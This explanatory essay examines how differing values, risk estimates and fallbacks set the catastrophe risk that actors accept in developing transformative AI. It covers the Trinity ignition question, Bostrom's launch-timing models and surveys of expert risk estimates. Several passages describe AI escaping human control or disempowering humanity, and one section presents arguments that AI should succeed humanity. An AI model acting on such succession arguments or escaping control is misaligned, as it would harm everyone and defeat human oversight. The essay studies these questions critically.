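# How actors with different values accept different risks in governing transformative AI

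## What it means to accept a risk on behalf of others

States, companies and other groups differ in how much danger they will accept to obtain powerful AI, and much of that danger falls on people who have no say in the decision. The groups differ partly in their values and partly in how likely they think a disaster is. Their positions also differ, because some would bear less of the harm than others or fear what a rival will do if they wait. Physicists faced the same problem in 1942, three years before the first nuclear test.

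### The atmospheric ignition question

That summer a small group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer was working in Berkeley, California, on the theory of nuclear bombs. One member, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy and heat more air, so in principle the reaction could spread around the world. Hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

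Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, described what happened next in a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He remembered a group of perhaps eight physicists. He worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it incredibly unlikely. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. At Los Alamos, where the project built the bomb, Teller then asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem more carefully. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists. The report found that, at any temperature, heated air loses more energy as radiation than fusion would supply, so the reaction dies out.

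In 1959 the writer Pearl S. Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown a chance above roughly three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the Earth, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The evidence for this limit is thin. Buck wrote fourteen years after the test and gave the number without quoting anyone directly. Horgan reports it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes Compton's condition from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. That version has no number and says the scientists had to reach a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe rejected the idea of a probability. He wrote that ignition was impossible and that Buck had misunderstood Compton,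 and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus is right to write that the estimate "allegedly" met the limit.

Jason Matheny, as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, passed on a conflicting account in which the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10%, and the proof that this was impossible came only after the test. Bethe said that Fermi never believed in the danger and took bets on it before the test as a joke. Bethe's version deserves more weight because he was there and Matheny does not say whose account he is repeating. But Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, and the written report dates from the year after the test, which is consistent with Matheny's account.

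Even if Bethe was right about the physics, others in 1945 had reason to question how far they should trust the calculation. Ord (2022), in a history of the bomb project, compares it with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The Los Alamos scientists expected that hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. They had spent far longer on that calculation than on the ignition one, and knew more about fusion by then. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the ignition argument contained a comparable mistake, and one in a hundred that such a mistake was hiding a real danger. The combined risk would then be ten in a million, three times the limit that Buck reported.

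Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the scientists' work, and Ord adds that the scientists had a reason to want a reassuring answer, since the bomb would help their country win. In his view, it was arguably not one nation's place, let alone a handful of scientists', to decide for the rest of humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* supposes that ordinary people would have refused even a very small chance of destroying the world and told the researchers to wait until they were sure. Since nobody asked them, this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

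### Transformative AI and the catastrophes feared from it

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy, security or human life on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its extreme case is superintelligence, which Nielsen (2026) defines in *Which Future?* as a system that can quickly learn to far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Catastrophe here means an irreversible global disaster, such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control over AI.

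People fear two main routes to catastrophe from AI. In one, AI systems pursuing their own goals become very powerful and destroy or displace humanity because doing so is convenient. In the other, AI speeds up science so much that somebody finds a cheap means of mass destruction, such as an engineered virus, before societies have built a defence. Nielsen worries most about the second and treats the first as a special case of it. He also reports that well-informed people disagree intensely about how plausible any of this is. Nobody has done a calculation for AI like the one Konopinski did for nitrogen.

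### A threshold for going ahead

Take an actor that must decide on some step, such as training a larger model or releasing one. Its *fallback* is what it expects to happen if it does not take the step: the world as it is, a later and safer attempt, or a rival's success. Let B be the gain from success and L the loss from catastrophe, both measured against the fallback. Let p be the actor's *risk estimate*, the probability it gives to catastrophe if it takes the step. On average the step is then worth (1 − p)B − pL, which is above zero when

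p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the actor's *risk tolerance*, or threshold, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still go ahead. The formula allows for only two outcomes and assumes that the actor chooses by expected value. Real decisions are more complicated, but the formula is enough to show where disagreements come from.

Suppose a government puts B at 100 and L at 900. Its threshold, which depends only on the ratio of B to L, is 100/1,000, or 10%. If it thinks the risk is 5%, going ahead is worth 95 − 45 = 50, so it proceeds. If it thinks the risk is 15%, going ahead is worth 85 − 135 = −50, so it stops.

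The formula can also be used to work out the values implied by a risk limit. To set the limit at three in a million, Compton would have had to regard the loss of the Earth (L) as about 333,000 times larger than the gain from having the bomb (B). His best-known remark on the subject was stricter. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, even one of three in a million.

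### Four sources of difference

**The actor's values** affect the threshold through B and L. A person-affecting moral view counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the interests of people who might come to exist, including far-future generations. A second government that holds an impersonal view might put L at 99,900 and leave B at 100, because those generations would still have a future if it held back. Its threshold is 0.1%, a hundredth of the first government's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has instead calculated thresholds starting from the life expectancy of people alive today.

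**How likely the actor thinks disaster is** changes p but not the threshold. Some dangers are best described by a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe arrives per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Even a small hazard adds up over time. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 9.6%, just below the first government's threshold of 10%.

Who bears the loss matters because an actor may count only its own share. Suppose a company receives the whole gain of 100 but counts only a tenth of the loss of 900. It would accept a risk of up to 100/190, or about 53%. People who receive a tenth of the gain and bear the full loss would accept a risk of only 10/910, or about 1.1%. Extinction would kill the company's directors too, but they can fully count their own deaths and still leave out everyone else's. Nielsen similarly argues that markets supply safety well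 when customers feel the harm at once and can see its source, as with air crashes, but badly when the harm takes decades to show or falls on third parties. He expects many of the harms from superintelligence to be of the second kind.

**The fallback, or what happens if the actor abstains,** can change the threshold a lot even when the actor's values and the danger of the step stay the same. Suppose success is worth +100, catastrophe −900, today's world 0 and the fallback F. Then B is 100 − F, L is F + 900, and the threshold is (100 − F)/1,000, which is 10% when F is 0. If waiting would lead to a later, safer attempt worth 80, the threshold drops to 2%. If waiting means that a hated rival wins, which the actor values at −400, it rises to 50%. In their race model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use the term enmity for how much worse a rival's success is for an actor than its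 own, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe). A careless rival raises the threshold even if the actor does not mind it winning. If the rival would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and otherwise leave the actor no worse off than today, F is −180 and the actor will accept a 28% risk.

The case for building the atomic bomb depended on what would happen if it was not built. Otto Frisch, whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls began the British programme, explained afterwards that some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, but Ord quotes him as saying after the war that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". Once it was clear that Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb, Joseph Rotblat saw no harm in going without one and, as Nielsen tells it, was the only physicist to leave the project.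 John Wheeler, for whom the alternative was a longer war, regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner, since his brother had died fighting in Italy in 1944.

### The same estimate with different actions, and the reverse

Two actors can agree on the probability and still act differently. At a shared estimate of 5%, the government with the 10% threshold goes ahead and the one with the 0.1% threshold refuses. Further research into the size of the danger will reconcile them only if it moves the estimate below 0.1% or above 10%. Actors can also disagree about the probability and act the same way. One that sees a 1% risk and tolerates 2% will proceed, as will one that sees 30% and tolerates 50%. If Buck's account is accurate, something like this happened with Bethe and Compton. Bethe thought the chance was nil, so his tolerance didn't matter, while Compton believed in a small chance that fell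 just inside his limit.

This makes it hard for outsiders to infer an actor's reasons from its conduct. A company that continues may think the danger is small, or it may think the danger is large but worth accepting. Evidence can settle a disagreement about the probability p, while a disagreement about the benefit B and the loss L calls for bargaining, compensation or law. Ord's remark about motivated thinking suggests that the two kinds of disagreement are not fully separate in practice, because an actor with much to gain from a low estimate of p is more likely to arrive at one.

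A low risk tolerance is also different from risk aversion. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. The government with the 0.1% threshold need not be risk-averse. It decides strictly by averages, and its threshold is low because it thinks the loss would be enormous. Risk aversion can lower a threshold. If the first government discounts its uncertain gain from 100 to 50, its threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. But risk aversion can also favor acting when abstaining is the bigger gamble, as it seemed to be to people who expected a German bomb.

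### Accepted and imposed risk

An actor accepts a risk when it knowingly takes that risk itself. *Imposed risk* is risk that one actor's choice places on people who did not agree to it. In the first nuclear test, the physicists accepted a risk for themselves and imposed it, at the same probability, on everyone else. Their willingness to take the risk did not settle whether it was acceptable to impose it on others.

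A fair objection is that governments put risks on people without asking each of them, and that abstaining can impose a risk too. If the United States had held back, its citizens might have faced a Germany that alone had the bomb. And if Teller's fear had been sound, a secret German test could have ignited the atmosphere too. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but he objects that the ignition question was decided without an outside check, an objection one can make without opposing the bomb.

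### Who can decide what

States can fund AI development, forbid it within their borders, run their own programmes, and make agreements with other states. They are also best placed to set a *common rule*, a single limit on speed or risk that binds every developer.

Companies choose what to build, what tests to run first and when to release. They also choose between *racing*, which is developing at full speed, and *pacing*, which is slowing down so that safety work can keep up. Several have written their own *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions, and they can revise it.

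Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cannot take them back. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a model of genomes from the Arc Institute. Its makers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, from the training data. Because the weights and code are public, he thinks others could almost certainly restore the missing ability quickly with further training. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. One developer who releases a model therefore decides for everyone. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step, the step tends to happen because the most optimistic of them decides. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

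The public bears most of the risk and has the least direct power over it. People can vote, protest or refuse to buy, but nobody asks them to approve a particular training run. Those who know more about a risk do not always have more power over it either. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others on the bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon before Japan had a chance to surrender on known terms. According to Ord, the petition went through James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman.

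## How values set the level of risk an actor will accept

The highest risk an actor will accept depends on what it counts as gains and losses, and people with different moral views disagree about both. Two people who agree on every fact about AI, including the chance of disaster, can still differ so much that one would accept a risk of up to 97% and the other no more than one in a hundred million. Nick Bostrom has explored the premises behind both figures in papers written 23 years apart.

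### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and asks when building superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people who already exist. He assumes that without it the average person would live 40 more years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If it goes badly, he supposes that everyone dies immediately.

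Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The cut-off is so high because, on this view, each person would lose only 40 years to extinction but gain 1,360 from success. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the cut-off would be 67%.

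Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. Replying to a critic under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The figure is only the level of risk above which building superintelligence would no longer raise average life expectancy. The calculation ignores who gets the extra years, values a person's thousandth year as much as their next one, and compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. His x also covers only extinction, whereas catastrophe as defined earlier includes a permanent loss of control that people survive.

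### What waiting is worth

Most of Bostrom's paper concerns a more realistic choice, in which people can wait while safety work reduces the danger. Waiting has a price on the person-affecting view, since people go on dying. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). Let r be the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk; a reduction of 10% a year gives r = 0.105. Bostrom writes life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finds the date at which it peaks. His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

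p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and p* remains 97%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, p* is 19%, and if it cuts the risk by 50% a year, p* is 3%. The person's values are the same in all three cases, but p* falls because waiting is a better alternative when it leads to a safer attempt later.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months, and at 5% there is no reason to wait. Very fast progress in reducing the risk shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it too because waiting reduces the risk so little.

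Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. A discount rate of 3% a year makes distant years count for less. It shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so there is much less to win by gambling, and the best launch date moves later. If life after a success is also twice as good as life today, the date moves earlier again. This effect has a ceiling, however. Even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34% when safety is improving by 10% a year, because waiting raises the odds of getting that life. (When the gap in quality is large enough, discounting itself starts to favour haste, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.)

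The last refinement is that each extra year of life may be worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom uses a moderate value from health economics, at which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. This makes the person only slightly more cautious.

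The waits below are Bostrom's, for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The cut-offs follow from his formulas.

| What the model includes | Cut-off if safety never improves | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
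| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits are probably too short because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives people an average of 40 more years, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. If the starting risk is 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 19. The right answer lies between these results, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

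Bostrom also expects safety work to progress in a burst when researchers first have the finished system to study, then more slowly. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system exists. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, it would be best to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He cautions that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways in which a badly run pause could do harm.

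### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner

Bostrom concludes that even among people who care only about their own lives, those who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier AI launch than those who are young and secure. The first group has less to lose, and many in it cannot wait for the risk to fall.

By the formula for p*, an older person who expects to live five more years and a younger one who expects sixty hardly disagree if the choice is between launching now and never. The older person should accept a risk of up to 99.6% and the younger up to 95.7%. If waiting cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the older person should launch once it is down to 65%, and the younger once it is down to 13%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the older person would launch today and the younger would wait almost 13 years.

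Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap. He infers that a prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst-off, would favour an earlier date. Someone who thinks that seventy years is a full life, and that more adds little, would favour a later date, because on that view the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

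Bostrom gives several reasons why none of this predicts what people will say they want. Groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. An old woman may prefer a slower pace for her grandchild's sake. People may care about generations not yet born, or want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. They may also misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

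### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, takes the impersonal view and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the rest of the universe by more than ten million years. During any delay, stars burn unused and a vast number of possible lives never happen. But stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it.

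If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. At that rate, getting superintelligence ten years sooner would justify an added risk of about one in a hundred million.

This threshold is too strict to apply directly, because it assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) adds the other dangers. In this model, humanity should wait until another year of safety work would raise the odds of success by no more than a year of exposure to those dangers would lower them. For example, if those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and safety work again cuts AI risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch when AI risk falls to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 38 years, compared with 9.4 on the person-affecting view. Binder was surprised how easily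 a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

The formula is nearly the same in both cases, but one uses the death rate of individuals and the other uses the hazard to civilisation. A person is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is, so a person should be in more of a hurry.

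This is also why Bostrom can give opposite advice without having become more optimistic about the danger. A year's delay in 2026 means about 62 million deaths, and on the person-affecting view, death is as complete a loss for each of those people as extinction would be. On the impersonal view, those deaths are terrible but humanity survives them, while extinction takes away everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He treats it as one of several competing moral theories that each get some say in an imagined "moral parliament". He had planned a matching analysis from the impersonal view but left it for later work.

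### How much risk higher incomes could justify

People expect AI to bring economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk that growth could justify. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger.

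Each further year with AI adds 10% to income and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them.

Under log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then stop after 40 years, when income has grown about 55-fold and a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. By that time the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount of welfare, society should stop sooner, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money but still risk their lives. With a standard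 curvature parameter of 2 (log utility has 1), it should stop after about four and a half years, when income is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

Neither utility function is unusual, so the model cannot give a single answer for an actor who wants AI for economic growth. Bostrom notes that the risk worth taking in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. AI could then save lives as well as end them, and extra years of life lose their value much more slowly than extra income does. A government that expects AI mainly to make its citizens richer therefore has a weaker case for taking the risk than one that expects it to cure ageing.

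### Welcoming AI successors

All these calculations count human extinction as a loss, but some thinkers deny that it has to be one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot* (1999), regards advanced machines as humanity's children and advises people to give the machines every advantage and bow out when humans can no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably take over from humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

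Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings with better lives. He reasons that people have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the sacrifice is fairly small. He adds that people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose, and that these beings could have better lives than humans do.

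A person who accepts this counts fewer outcomes as catastrophes. The government in the earlier example values success at +100 and catastrophe at −900, so its threshold is 10%. If it came to believe that half of all catastrophes would leave behind a civilisation of AIs as good as success, the average catastrophe would be worth −400 and the threshold would double to 20%. If it believed this of all of them, it would proceed whatever the probability of catastrophe.

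Much depends on whether the AIs would have experiences, and whether those experiences would be good. These are questions of fact that the choice of values cannot settle, and Bostrom's 2026 paper sets digital minds aside. Shiller's argument assumes that people choose what their successors will be like. An AI that escapes human control may have traits that nobody chose, so one can accept the whole argument and still regard that outcome as a disaster. Moravec's comparison with children has a similar gap, because children usually succeed their parents' generation as it grows old, without killing it.

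### Refusing the gamble

Other people object to weighing gains against extinction at all, or allow it only under strict conditions.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Since a right without exceptions would forbid driving, Hansson allows one person to expose another to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test because nearly everyone both causes the danger and benefits from the roads. An early launch of superintelligence would have trouble passing it. In the example above, a launch at 50% was best for the person with five years left but much too soon for the person with sixty, and a rise in average life expectancy would not make that launch advantageous to the younger person.

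Hans Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that individuals may stake their own lives but have a duty never to stake the existence of humanity as a whole. He allows some desperate gambles to escape a supreme evil but none to win a supreme good, since people can live without the latter. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery challenges this position, because if ageing is a fatal disease, launching superintelligence is an attempt to escape an evil. Jonas could answer that ageing kills each person while humanity goes on, so the comparison fails for humanity as a whole, which is what he wants to protect.

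Religious objections often concern what AI is meant to achieve more than the chance of disaster. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI, warns that looking to AI as a substitute for God would be idolatry, but it sets no limit on the risk of extinction. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that many religious or simply conservative people find the pursuit of immortality repellent, perhaps almost as much as the end of humanity. Someone with this view would gain close to nothing from success, or even lose by it, and so would accept no risk, however small.

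In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues use the mathematics of ruin to argue that a society that keeps taking small risks of total destruction will eventually be destroyed. Where harm could be total, they would therefore drop ordinary cost-benefit analysis and require whoever proposes the action to show that it is almost certainly safe. This argument about repeated risks fits a series of increasingly powerful AI systems better than a single launch that permanently ends the danger. The usual reply is that abstaining may also risk ruin. If another technology could destroy humanity and AI could prevent it, a rule against any risk of ruin would forbid both developing AI and abstaining.

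### Objections to the life-expectancy argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Bostrom has in effect answered this in the discussion under his paper, where he wrote that a surgical patient makes the final decision, but one can still work out the trade-offs to help the patient choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. It also means the results are advice for whoever has the right to decide, and a company cannot treat them as permission.

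Häggström also complains that Bostrom's stated limits give him deniability, because if critics call the advice reckless, he can say that he only followed one moral view to see where it led. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the other for a future that may never come. In a comment under the paper, Jan Kulveit similarly predicted that people would quote it as vague support for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Bostrom begins the paper's conclusion by restricting the analysis to existing people, but a few lines later he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence in an unqualified sentence that is easy to quote alone.

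Kulveit's main objection is that the model misdescribes existing people, who want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. An analysis limited to existing people must still include what they care about. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours haste, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He also suggests that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining it. He agrees that people want the world to go on, and says that this wish belongs in the analysis he has postponed.

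The last of these replies is a large concession, as another reader showed by recalculating the model. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months and could expect 1,120 more years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of all future generations could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months. The same sacrifice delayed every launch date in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years. So a modest concern for future generations, far short of the impersonal view, removes most of the case for launching quickly.

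Whether people have that much concern for future generations is disputed. Bostrom and some of his readers point out that governments spend far more on present voters than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. Others answer that countries plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades or centuries, and that nearly any politician would be appalled at the prospect of universal infertility, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Both observations can be true, because people may give future generations much less weight than themselves and still give them a tenth as much.

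A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the now-or-never calculation, an AI that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each is as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone that long. Most people would call the first monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about the future should think the second even worse, since the 3% who survive the first could have descendants.

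Bostrom replied that the calculation was never meant to settle what is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The first distinction does not help a developer who decides to launch, because launching is more than letting technology advance. The point about inequality is sounder, but it brings in a value that the calculation leaves out. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses life expectancy as the only test, which Bostrom says he does not.

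Other readers questioned the payoffs. One asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by roughly 0.0005 years, and the now-or-never cut-off would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. Another noted that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If one catastrophe in ten meant 1,400 years of life for each person, each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the cut-off would drop to 88%. Several asked about other ways to extend life, and Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If medicine without superintelligence gave people 200 more years, the best wait at a 50% initial risk would rise from 9.4 years to about 24.

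### Thresholds by value system

In the figures below, Jones's risks build up over years of use, while the others concern a single launch. "Derived" means the number follows from stated premises, which may still be wrong. "Guess" means no text gives a number and the entry is an interpretation.

| Value system | Highest risk accepted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only, now or never, 1,400 years to gain | 97% | Derived |
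| Existing people only, now or never, 20 extra years to gain | 33% | Derived |
| Existing people only, safety improving 10% a year | 19% | Derived |
| The same, for someone with 60 years left | 13% | Derived, with an invented person |
| The same, for someone with 5 years left | 65% | Derived, with an invented person |
| Income growth, log utility | 33% over 40 years | Derived |
| Income growth, value of extra income falling faster | 4% over 4.5 years | Derived |
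| All future generations, no other dangers, ten years gained | 1 in 100 million | Derived |
| All future generations, other dangers of 0.1% a year, safety improving 10% a year | 0.9% | Derived, with an invented hazard |
| AI successors welcome | 20% if half of catastrophes leave a good successor, no limit if all do | Guess |
| Right not to be put at risk | Zero unless the system is fair and benefits each person exposed | Guess |
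| Consent of a solid majority | Whatever the majority agrees to | Guess |
| Duty never to stake humanity | Zero, with a possible exception to escape a supreme evil | Guess |
| Religious rejection of the prize | Zero | Guess |
| Precaution against ruin | Close to zero until developers show that the system is safe | Guess |

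## How different estimates of the danger change decisions

Among people who study or build AI, estimates of the danger range from below 1% to above 50%, so two actors willing to accept the same level of risk can make opposite choices.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, beginning in 2016. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues and asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very large numbers, which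 raised the mean.

AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

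Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of predicting world events accurately, have tended to worry less than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the specialists. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest results from the institute's standing panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of all people over a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

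Two other polls use different thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts for anonymous estimates in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a smaller poll of AI researchers by the news site Cybernews.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period and condition | Result |
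|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, slow progress | Median 2% |
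| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2100, rapid progress | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% of respondents gave at least 10% |

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at the leading AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on safety, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In filmed interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,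 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

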